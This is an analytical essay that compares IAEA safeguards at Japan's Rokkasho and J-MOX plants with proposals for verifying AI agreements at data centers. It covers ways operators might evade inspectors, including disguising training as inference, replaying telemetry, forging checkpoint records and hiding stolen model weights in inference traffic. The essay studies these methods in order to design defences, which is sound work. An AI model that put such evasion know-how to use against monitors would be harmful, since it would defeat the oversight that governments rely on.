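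The IAEA set up its J-MOX project in 2005, as soon as it received the first design information and five years before construction began. A joint technical committee was in place by early 2006 and normally meets twice a year. It reviews the requirements, designs, test plans and test results for shared equipment, and must approve each stage before the next can begin. At Rokkasho, the IAEA had no list of requirements ready when the builders needed it. Because the J-MOX committee has to review the requirements, somebody has to write them down, at least for the shared equipment.

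More recently, JNFL has given the IAEA virtual tours of the unbuilt plant. Since 2023, JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese safeguards office have met by video every two weeks to look at a three-dimensional model and agree where to put instruments. In January 2024, a JNFL specialist who had worked on J-MOX joined the IAEA to review drawings and help JNFL and the agency understand each other. Some of the measuring systems are improved versions of those inspectors already use at the older plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, so the IAEA knows more about their weaknesses than it did about those of most of Rokkasho's equipment.

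The work is clearly better organized than it was at Rokkasho, but one old difficulty remains and another may. The IAEA first drafted its safeguards approach for J-MOX in 2006. About eighteen years later, when Chew and colleagues wrote, it was still revising the draft to match newer goals for Japan as a whole. They also do not say whether JNFL's contracts leave room for changes at the inspectors' request, and the lack of such room was half of the problem at Rokkasho.

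Early planning has turned out to have a cost of its own. JNFL began building J-MOX in October 2010 and stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It did not resume work on the main building until September 2022. The IAEA had based its budget on a plant that would open in 2012, and inflation has made those figures useless. Instruments that it buys too soon may deteriorate in storage, and their software may be out of date before anyone switches them on. Cameras are less of a worry because the agency can use them elsewhere. (Data centers go up much faster, so there the danger is more likely to be that inspectors are late.)

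J-MOX was about 17 percent built at the end of July 2024, according to Aomori Prefecture. JNFL then postponed its completion to fiscal 2027, World Nuclear News reported in *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*, and expects the first fuel in fiscal 2030. Until the builders have installed the instruments and inspectors have tried to use them, J-MOX is evidence that the IAEA and Japan changed how they plan, but not that the plant is easier to inspect.

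## Sharing instruments, data and costs

The IAEA could not pay for or staff everything inspectors needed at Rokkasho. The LASCAR experts advised it to share equipment with the Japanese inspectorate and sometimes with JNFL, the operator. Sharing spread the cost but also created a new expense, because the IAEA had to make sure its partners could not tamper with the data.

### The burden on the IAEA

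In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Rokkasho and THORP would each need roughly 45 inspectors. The IAEA then had about 200 inspectors and inspection assistants worldwide. It could limit its work at THORP but had to cover all of Rokkasho.

The standard safeguards agreement also limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. For a reprocessing plant, the yearly ceiling in person-days is 30 times the square root of the plutonium throughput in kilograms. A person-day lets one inspector into the plant for up to eight hours. For a plant that handles 6,400 kg a year, the ceiling is:

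30 × √6,400 = 30 × 80 = 2,400 person-days

This is enough to keep two inspectors in the plant around the clock all year, with 210 person-days left for other visits. But because of the square root, the ceiling rises much more slowly than the throughput. The ceiling for a plant of Tokai's size is about 850 person-days, so Rokkasho's is less than three times as high, although it handles eight times the plutonium.

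The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that ten full-time inspectors could use up all 2,400 days, but it does not explain why this is so far below its other estimate of 45 inspectors. The lower figure assumes that inspectors spend every working day inside the plant, with no time for travel, training or evaluating data elsewhere.

Instruments that run unattended can replace some inspectors. Ehinger and Johnson write that a plant close to Vienna might have relied more on people, but Rokkasho's remote location made unattended systems necessary. People still had to specify, install and test Rokkasho's more than 50 systems and about 70 cameras, and then keep them working. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that the IAEA cannot afford the safeguards equipment for a large commercial plant by itself, and that the operator should provide the largest share of both money and staff.

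Japan's government also contributes people. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists a staff of 160, including 30 qualified inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and an annual budget of $30 million. The center inspects facilities throughout Japan for the state, so only part of its staff and budget goes to Rokkasho.

### The advice to share

Joint-use equipment provides data to two or more of the IAEA, the state inspectorate and the operator. LASCAR recommended it because it saves money and because reprocessing plants have little room for duplicate instruments. How strongly the forum favored it is less clear, because Ehinger and Johnson write in one place that the forum considered independent instruments preferable, and in another that it recommended joint-use systems, "and preferably operator systems". The experts may have preferred independent instruments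 in principle but expected sharing to be normal.

The standard agreement also supports sharing. It requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and to avoid unnecessary duplication, as Tolk and Zendel (2009) note in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel at the IAEA. They add that sharing can reduce the time inspectors and technicians spend near radiation.

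Rokkasho followed this advice almost everywhere. Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 kinds of equipment at the plant. The IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate share 12 of them with each other and another five with JNFL as well. The only one not for joint use is a portable set that inspectors use to weigh and check bottles of uranium.

Sharing with the state is not much safer than sharing with the operator, because although the state inspectorate checks the operator, the IAEA's job is to check the state.

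### How inspectors can trust a shared instrument

Before the IAEA approves an instrument, specialists look for ways to defeat it. They assume the adversary is the operator, supported by its government (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008, *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*). Tolk and Zendel write that this adversary could know everything about the instrument except its passwords and secret keys, and could probably get a copy to practice on. It could break into a cabinet and replace the damaged one with a perfect copy. It could also change the reading without touching the instrument, by placing shielding or a radioactive source near the detector.

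Johnson and Ehinger say that, against such an adversary, authentication must guarantee that the data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered, removed or substituted them. It must also prevent the operator from using shared data to adjust its declarations, and the state from using its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator evade inspection or obstruct an inquiry into a discrepancy. For unattended instruments, they want the level of assurance that banks and intelligence agencies expect for sensitive information.

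Much of the protection is physical. Inspectors seal the sensors, the cables that carry raw signals and the cabinets that process them inside tamper-indicating enclosures. These show that somebody has broken in, but do not keep intruders out. Inspectors have to examine the surfaces regularly for damage, and at some plants they need scaffolding to reach them.

Inside the enclosure, the instrument uses a secret key to calculate a code from each set of readings, and sends the code with the data. The inspectors' software checks that the code matches the data. If somebody changes a reading on the way, the code no longer matches, and nobody can produce a valid new one without the key. Data signed this way can therefore travel through unprotected cables. In at least one case, according to Tolk and colleagues, the data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers. But anyone who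 intercepts the data can still read them, so the IAEA also has to encrypt whatever it does not want to share.

A signature cannot show that a reading was wrong from the start. If somebody puts shielding in front of a neutron detector, the instrument will sign a reading that is too low. Inspectors therefore need other checks. They can compare data from neighboring tanks, connect a portable pressure gauge, test a detector with a sealed source of known strength, or take a sample at short notice. (Inspectors at a data center would have the same problem with any monitoring device that the operator could reach.)

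The IAEA's own experts or an outside team may carry out the search for weaknesses. Shared equipment needs a further analysis of the system as the partners will use it, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement. Johnson and Ehinger want outside tests for every system, including those the IAEA alone owns. Such tests can expose small faults. For example, if a motion sensor switches on a camera, somebody who can see the signal between them can learn how much movement triggers the sensor.

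These precautions often frustrate the IAEA's partners, who ask why it does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would in many cases let the partners alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA's findings would then no longer be independent. When people ask whether anybody has ever tampered with the IAEA's equipment, Tolk and Zendel write, the only valid answer without adequate authentication is "I don't know". Authentication also protects honest operators, who could come under suspicion if unprotected data contained an unexplained error.

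### Why the operator declares first

Inspectors' data can help a dishonest operator even if nobody tampers with the data. Every measurement has some error, and an operator who knew the inspectors' result could take advantage of that error. Under IAEA policy, neither the operator nor the state should normally see the agency's measurements until the agency has received the operator's declaration.

An operator who sees the inspectors' measurement before declaring its own figure can use the measurement error to hide plutonium. Suppose a batch contains 16 kg of plutonium and the inspectors' measurement has a random error of 1 percent, or 0.16 kg. If they get 15.8 kg, the operator can declare 15.8 kg too and keep 0.2 kg off the books without creating a discrepancy. If they get more than 16 kg, the operator declares the true amount. This would gain about 0.064 kg per batch on average, so hiding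 8 kg would take about 125 batches, or less than four months at 400 batches a year. So many exact matches would look suspicious, but a careful operator could vary its figures. An operator who has to declare first cannot know which way the inspectors' error will go.

The rule means that even an honest operator may have to wait for data from an instrument in its own plant. Tolk and colleagues write that joint use may be unsuitable if the delay causes serious problems. Johnson and Ehinger want operators to have fast accounting systems so that they can make their declarations, and receive the shared data, sooner.

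The rule also cannot cover everything at Rokkasho, because JNFL already has the reading wherever inspectors receive a copy of the signal from JNFL's own sensors. Among the monitored tanks, the IAEA can withhold data only for the 12 where it has separate gauges.

### Adding security after installation

Most of the joint-use systems at Rokkasho were originally designed with little or no authentication. Johnson and Ehinger write that modifying them raised their total cost significantly, though they give no figures. They think earlier talks with the developers and proper vulnerability tests could have avoided much of the work.

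Tolk and colleagues describe an unnamed plant whose designers put the sensors far from the electronics that digitized their signals. Nobody had enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit, a protective pipe, so technicians later had to install several hundred meters of it in the finished building. They could pull the cable through only a limited length of pipe at a time, so they also had to add sealed junction boxes. Inspectors then had to keep checking both the pipe and the seals. Much of the conduit would have been unnecessary if the designers had put the electronics near the sensors.

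At Rokkasho, inspectors had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but they could not justify the cost of authenticating it, so a simple instrument of their own was the better choice for this kind of waste. They check drums at random with a gamma-ray detector on a trolley. Each measurement takes around 15 minutes, and the detector should be able to find less than a gram of plutonium.

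The forum had warned that shared instruments would need authentication, so the problem should not have surprised anybody. But the builders may not have known exactly what the IAEA would accept. The joint-use policy that Tolk and colleagues cite took effect on 26 April 2006, less than four weeks after safeguards at Rokkasho formally began. People designing instruments in the 1990s could not have followed that policy, though the IAEA may have had earlier rules.

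Shared equipment is also awkward to maintain. The operator cannot open a sealed instrument without an IAEA inspector present, even if it has broken down. The IAEA must approve every software change, and a large one may require a new vulnerability test. In return, the operator does not have to pay to maintain these parts. Johnson and Ehinger recommend instruments that have parts inspectors can swap on site and that diagnose their own faults well enough for technicians in Vienna to tell the inspectors what to replace.

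A later device could make it easier to share an operator's existing instruments. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes the device, which engineers insert in the signal path as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors a secure copy of the data without interfering with the plant. Sandia developed it, and engineers have tested it at Springfields, a nuclear site in Britain. It cannot show whether the sensor is reading correctly, so inspectors would still need the other checks. Finch and colleagues suggest starting where the operator's data are unlikely to be sensitive, such as the weights and movements of spent fuel at a plant that packs it for burial.

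### The inspectors' data system

Inspectors also needed software to compare this data with the operator's declarations. The IAEA developed the Integrated Inspector Information System (I3S) for Rokkasho. Based on that experience, Johnson and Ehinger say such a system should collect instrument readings, reports of equipment faults, laboratory results, and the operator's accounts and schedules. It should flag discrepancies automatically and let inspectors trace them back to the original data. It should also have no physical connection to the plant's operating systems, so that it cannot interfere with production.

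The IAEA began developing its data system, I3S, "much too late", according to Johnson and Ehinger. Its project office spent the early years choosing instruments and planning how to verify the design. Software can compare a declaration with a tank reading only if both identify the tank and the time in a compatible way. The late start meant changing the format of JNFL's declarations and the procedures for sending them, and both changes were costly.

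This delay is harder to excuse than the IAEA's failure to say early which changes it wanted to the plant itself. The agency could have agreed with JNFL on what a declaration should contain and how to send it before knowing where every camera would go. Johnson and Ehinger write that the operator, the state and the IAEA all found it expensive and frustrating to design their data systems when the plant was almost finished. Each party needs its own system, but the three systems have to work together.

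### The shared laboratory and the sealed drawings

The on-site laboratory is the clearest success of sharing at Rokkasho. Without one, preparing a sample, shipping it to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and analyzing it could take up to three months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That is far too slow, because a state could turn plutonium nitrate into bomb parts within weeks.

The IAEA and Japan have operated the laboratory together since 2005, according to the NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* reports that staff from the Nuclear Material Control Center and the IAEA jointly measure the uranium and plutonium in the samples. Johnson and Ehinger rate the results as highly as those from Austria. Analysts can work with larger samples and return their waste to the plant's process. JNFL has less paperwork and fewer samples to prepare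 for shipping, which also reduces the chance of an accident.

The samples still travel through JNFL's pneumatic tubes, so the IAEA had to authenticate the transfers. Inspectors supply the sample containers and have their own sensors at important points in the network. The sensors record how long each container takes to reach the sampling bench and return to the laboratory. Containers move at 20 meters a second, so a detour of 200 meters would make one arrive ten seconds late.

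Such a laboratory can be expensive to build and run. The partners need procedures that let each of them reach its own conclusions, and an alternative if the laboratory has to close. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes shipping so many samples elsewhere while the plant is running as impractical. JNFL, the plant's operator, therefore agreed to let the safeguards analysis take place in its own laboratory if the shared one closed. This would avoid a long delay, but inspectors would depend on the operator's premises for one of their most important independent checks.

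The operator has to show inspectors some design documents that it does not want to leave the plant. Johnson and Ehinger advise keeping the number of such documents small. The most sensitive drawings stay at the plant under both an IAEA seal and a state seal, so neither side can open the store without the other finding out. The IAEA can then be confident that nobody has replaced a drawing it has already checked, and the state can be confident that inspectors have not copied one in private. But inspectors have to go to the plant to consult the drawings.

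### Separate instruments where possible

The IAEA and Japan chose joint use again for the J-MOX fuel plant. Chew and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and JNFL will each own and maintain some of the equipment, and standard components should reduce the cost. One of JNFL's systems will measure plutonium left in work cabinets. The IAEA is still working out how to split that system's signal securely, but this time it is doing so before the system is installed.

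Johnson and Ehinger came to prefer separate instruments, and in 2009 they "highly recommended" that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own wherever possible. They thought that if the IAEA had owned and controlled the measuring equipment at Rokkasho, it might have been cheaper, because authentication would have cost less. In 2010 they wrote more cautiously that separate systems "may be a better choice when possible".

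The cautious version is easier to defend because no cost comparison is offered. An IAEA-owned instrument still stands in someone else's plant, so it also needs seals, signed data and vulnerability tests. The main advantage of ownership is that the operator and the state have less access to the data and know less about how the instrument performs. But separate instruments for the IAEA, the operator and the state would cost more to buy and take up more space.

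Ehinger and Johnson accept that physical constraints will always force the parties to share some systems. Even the IAEA's separate gauges take readings through dip tubes built into the plant, so the air trapped in the input tank would have distorted the reading of any gauge connected to them, whoever owned it.

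## What inspectors could measure at a large AI data center

A large AI data center holds thousands of accelerators, specialized chips for training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Both use the same accelerators, so an inspector walking through the building cannot tell which is happening.

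The idea of verifying compliance with AI rules by monitoring chips goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He wanted governments to be confident that nobody was using large numbers of accelerators to train a model in breach of agreed rules, while companies kept their models and data private. Accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The operator would keep enough records to prove how it had trained the model in the snapshot, and inspectors would track the supply of chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Later researchers have worked on all these ideas and added sensors outside the chips to the proposals.

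### What an agreement might ask

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026. Nobody has yet written the rules that would determine what inspectors measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework the IAEA uses and identifies four things to confirm.

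| What inspectors would confirm | Main evidence | Closest counterpart at a reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has no large undeclared group of accelerators | Serial numbers, seals, cameras, tracking from the factory | Counting fuel assemblies and sealed canisters |
| Declared accelerators do no large undeclared work | Hours of use, power, network traffic | The material balance in the process area |
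| The declared workload is the one the operator ran | Signed records, re-running samples of the work | Inspectors' own samples from the tanks |
| The declared workload obeys the rules | Tests of the model, data and code | None, because the state may own plutonium as long as it declares it |

An operator who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Accurate chip counts, for example, are of little use if nobody can tell what the chips are doing. The last check depends on how well anyone can test a model for dangerous abilities, which is a separate research problem.

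Baker and colleagues consider only work that would occupy thousands of accelerators for several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error of many of the methods, and policing them would mean intruding on much smaller users.

Secrecy makes all of this harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that lets a state confirm that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Its report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines how this might work for five families of agreement. An inspector can take a plutonium sample without learning a reprocessing company's trade secrets, but at a data center the weights and code that inspectors would want to check are themselves secret.

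### Counting the accelerators

Accelerators are the easiest part of the problem because they are discrete items that can be counted without measurement error. An inspector can read a serial number, seal a server cabinet and point a camera at the door. Random checks also work well. If an operator has moved 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators to another site, an inspector who looks for 300 chosen at random from the full 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

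Much of this needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center as highly feasible in under two years, since existing fences and cameras are probably good enough. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and put on-site inspection among those that states could use now.

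A registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction is further off, as is checking a chip's location remotely, though Ansari thinks both need engineering more than research. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

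A count would miss accelerators that were never on the list. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023, and they expect chips already in use to be a challenge for any tracking system. Inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does, but they would not find a second building this way. Hidden accelerators may not need to be in one place. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

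### Accounting for their use

Once inspectors know how many accelerators there are, they need to know how much work the accelerators did. Take an illustrative data center with 100,000 accelerators, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of that rate, a figure known as their utilization:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year

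An error of 1 percent in the usage records comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or the work of 1,000 accelerators for a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. So a 1 percent error could hide a training run that exceeds the European threshold and takes more than half as many operations as GPT-4's did.

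If that 1 percent is the standard deviation, the 3.3-sigma rule for plutonium gives a smallest reliably detectable amount of about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice the amount used to train GPT-4. Even so, detecting 10²⁵ operations here looks easier in theory than detecting one significant quantity of plutonium at Rokkasho, because 10²⁵ operations is about 0.8 percent of this data center's yearly work, while one significant quantity is 0.125 percent of the plutonium that an 800-tonne plant handles in a year. At a data center ten times as large, 10²⁵ operations would be only about 0.08 percent of the yearly work, which is below the plutonium figure.

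The more serious problem is that 1 percent is optimistic. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to work out an accelerator's rate of computation from outside, because utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent depending on the hardware, the workload and how well engineers have written the code. Inspectors could count the hours that accelerators were active and estimate how many hours the declared work should have needed, but for that estimate they would have to assume a utilization.

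Suppose the operator declares enough work to fill the year at 40 percent utilization, but its engineers have reached 44 percent without disclosing it. The work then takes only 332 days. In the other 33 days, the data center can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations, over twelve times the European threshold. The meters would show busy accelerators all year, as declared. If inspectors assumed 44 percent as a precaution, an honest operator that achieved only 40 percent would appear to have 33 days of undeclared computing. Inspectors face the same choice between missed losses and false alarms with plutonium, but here the uncertainty comes partly from the skill of the operator's programmers.

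Inspectors could try to avoid the assumption by measuring the electricity used and multiplying it by the operations an accelerator performs per unit of energy. Data centers already meter their power. But energy efficiency varies with the type of calculation, the speed of the chip and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, so this effect alone could be larger than the error in the example. Metering a whole building takes only a few instruments but includes the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. Metering each accelerator is more precise but might require changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues think the error could be small for any given type of work, but nobody has demonstrated this at a large data center.

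A counter inside the accelerator would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding software faults, and anyone who can access the chip's built-in software can also access the counters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version, in which a separate processor in a secure enclosure guards each accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building this hardware into new accelerators and adding it to existing ones.

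According to Ansari, the guard processor would monitor all instructions and data that pass in and out and could count the operations. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Ansari says nobody has a working prototype of such a meter for AI chips. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

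### What power readings reveal about the work

An accelerator's power draw also changes from moment to moment in a pattern that depends on the work it is doing. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether an operator could disguise this pattern, but two studies have since attempted such a test.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the software to catch them. Against types of disguise it had not seen before, the software was right about 92 percent of the time on average, but only 43 percent of the time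 against the hardest type.

About 3 percent of non-training runs triggered false alarms. At that rate, inspectors who checked all 100,000 accelerators at a data center that ran only inference would get about 3,000 false alarms each time.

The readings also come from software that the operator controls, so the operator could replay earlier readings from an approved job while running something else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume special hardware that would prevent this. The IAEA had the same authentication problem at Rokkasho, and the problem has no finished solution at data centers either.

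Inspectors would avoid this weakness by using their own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy.

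The method works because training has steps that inference lacks. In both, data passes forward through the model to produce an output. In training, the accelerator then works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mainly on the speed of the memory, so the chip draws less power during this step, and the probe detects the dip.

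Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Their software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth, which updates only a small part of the model and surrounds each brief update with decoy inference, between 48 and 88 percent of the time. After they added a rule that looks for the dip in power, it caught the fourth at least 98 percent of the time. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more accelerators or more time.

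These are good results for one accelerator running fairly small models, of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight accelerators in one machine, while a large training run uses thousands. Both methods identify only the type of work. They could support a ban on all training at a site, but if an agreement allowed some training, inspectors would need to know whether a given run was the permitted one. The probe also wouldn't help with the accounts, because it detects rapid changes in current and cannot measure the steady current that makes up most of the electricity use.

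### Watching the network traffic

Accelerators that work on the same model exchange data. Inspectors could install network taps, devices that copy this traffic, and compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. Taps between individual accelerators would show the most, but Baker and colleagues write that to install them, engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most closely guarded connections in the industry. Taps between servers are easier to install but show less. One of these taps could still carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. No one has yet worked out how to tell from these samples whether the data center ran only the declared code.

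*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connections between the data center and the outside world. A gateway would calculate a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data, but does not reveal it. The inspectorate would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the original data. Later, inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work.

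Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters divide the light in the cables, so the operator can see every hash that leaves and confirm that nothing else does. The gateway also rewrites each packet's header and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide a message in either.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on total traffic. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. This is less of an improvement on plutonium accounting than it sounds, because a theft of fixed size becomes a smaller share as traffic grows. One terabyte of weights, sent out once from a data center that sends out 100 terabytes a day, is about 0.003 percent of the year's traffic. Inspectors would need well over 100,000 checks for the same chance of finding it.

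The gateway would make it harder to send the result of an undeclared training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Other measures would have to stop people from carrying the result out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the gateway but have not yet built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly modest material costs.

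### Checking that the declared work is the real work

An operator could declare a harmless training run and use the accelerators for a different one. One defense is to have each accelerator run only approved system software, which would log the code, data and results and sign the log with a secret key. Several chip designers already sell or plan versions of the underlying security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot to test a model confidentially.

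Inspectors would find it hard to trust the chip, because the operator keeps it in its own building and a company from the operator's country may have designed it. Baker and colleagues found that the record of such features is mixed at best. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari adds that the existing systems are better suited to limited checks on single accelerators than to training runs that use thousands.

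Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would choose two neighboring checkpoints, resume training from the first with the declared code and data, and check whether they arrive at the second. They would control the computers used for this, but the operator would prevent those computers from sending out its secrets. Like the shared laboratory at Rokkasho, this arrangement would let inspectors analyze samples without taking them away.

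A match shows that the declared process can produce the declared result, but not that the operator followed it. An operator might join the records of two different training runs. If the record has 1,000 segments and only the one containing the join is false, inspectors who repeat 50 segments chosen at random have a 5 percent chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that need less computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Another precaution is to make the operator process its training data in a random order that it did not choose, since many forgeries depend on a carefully arranged sequence. This does not work when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

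Researchers have tested some of these defenses, but only in limited experiments, and someone may still invent a forgery that passes all of them. Results can also differ slightly when nobody is cheating, because the same program does not always give identical answers on different hardware. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without leaving room for cheating.

Repeating inference is easier because each answer is a separate, short calculation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that recalculates answers to check whether the declared model would have produced them. The aim is to catch a thief who hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. In tests on one open model with 30 billion parameters, the method left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to use, with one false alarm in 10,000. At that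 rate, a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days.

Cryptography might eventually let an operator prove a claim about a training run without revealing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (March 2025) concluded that even the most efficient general-purpose methods would need significant optimization to handle a whole training run. The *zkLLMPoT* (2026) prototype, after some preparation, generates a proof about the outcome of training in under a minute, and a computer can check it in less than half a second. Earlier systems took longer to generate a proof for a single training step of a much smaller model. But the prototype's benchmarks used synthetic inputs, and no proof about one training run can rule out another that the operator never mentioned.

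These methods all depend on equipment that somebody might tamper with. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. It is unclear how well this would work, because a government could confine a violation to a few loyal people. Fewer people may also know about a violation if AI systems write more of the code.

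### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the IAEA's methods offers for AI. The methods fit best when applied to the accelerators themselves. The use of accelerators is more like the flow of solution through a reprocessing plant, but it differs from plutonium in ways that affect almost every method.

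A material balance works because plutonium does not disappear, but computation has no such balance. Accelerators often repeat a calculation during training because this is faster than fetching the stored answer, so they perform more operations than training requires. An operator can also add useless steps to a program, or claim to have run the same job twice. Inspectors and the operator have to agree on how to count computation before inspectors can say that any is missing.

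Inspectors also get only one chance to measure computation. The operator of the Tokai fuel plant could go back and recover most of its missing powder, but a data center keeps no stock of past computation to measure again. If the operator deletes the results and records of an undeclared run, inspectors have only the readings they took at the time. However, an operator cannot save unused computing time for later, so keeping accelerators idle in reserve costs money.

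The model weights that a data center produces are even less like plutonium. Copying them leaves the original unchanged, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. A seal on one copy gives inspectors no information about the others, and controls on outgoing traffic help only until the first copy gets out. Inspectors might verify every step of a training run and still not know, a month later, how many data centers are running the model.

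AI also has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. The 8 kg figure reflects what a bomb physically requires, but no number of operations makes a model dangerous in the same way. The European Union chose 10²⁵ operations as its threshold. The United States required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ until it withdrew the requirement in January 2025. At the data center in the example, 10²⁶ operations is about 8 percent of the year's work and 10²⁵ is about 0.8 percent, so inspectors applying the lower threshold would have to detect one-tenth as much computation.

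Developers can also produce a more capable model while staying under a threshold. Ansari lists several ways, such as training an existing model further, training a new model on a larger one's answers, or letting a finished model use more computation on each answer. A limit on training would not apply to the last of these, because it moves the work from training to inference.

Any threshold will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed since 1992. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴, or 0.1 percent of the data center's yearly work. Inspectors would then need about the same relative precision as at Rokkasho, with much poorer instruments.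 Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. They think inspectors should concentrate on the newest and largest models, so that governments have time to understand them and prepare defenses before others can build equally capable ones cheaply.

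## How states could design data-center verification in advance

When Rokkasho's builders needed to know what inspectors wanted, the IAEA had no list to give them, and JNFL's contracts later made changes difficult. A forum for AI data centers would have to write such a list much faster. Researchers have already proposed most of the equipment that would go on it, but they have written less about when each item has to be in place and who should decide. Baker and colleagues, for example, mostly do not address how to design institutions.

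### The building sequence

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free satellite images show when builders clear the land for a data center and put on the roofs. Sharper images show the cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much power the computers will draw. Once a building has its roof, workers fit out the interior, install the racks of servers and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes this takes 150 days unless the power or cooling is late.

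Large sites usually open in stages. Oracle owns a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. According to Epoch AI, it had the computing power of about 130,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in September 2025, 510,000 in May 2026, and more than a million by late November.

| Stage | What inspectors would want | When adding it becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Site, power and cooling | Early drawings, separate meters for computing and cooling, land for an inspectors' building | After the owner orders the electrical equipment (the building can come later) |
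| Halls and cabling | Visits before the walls close, few doors, camera positions, spare cable routes, circuits that inspectors can meter row by row | After the roof is on and the fit-out begins |
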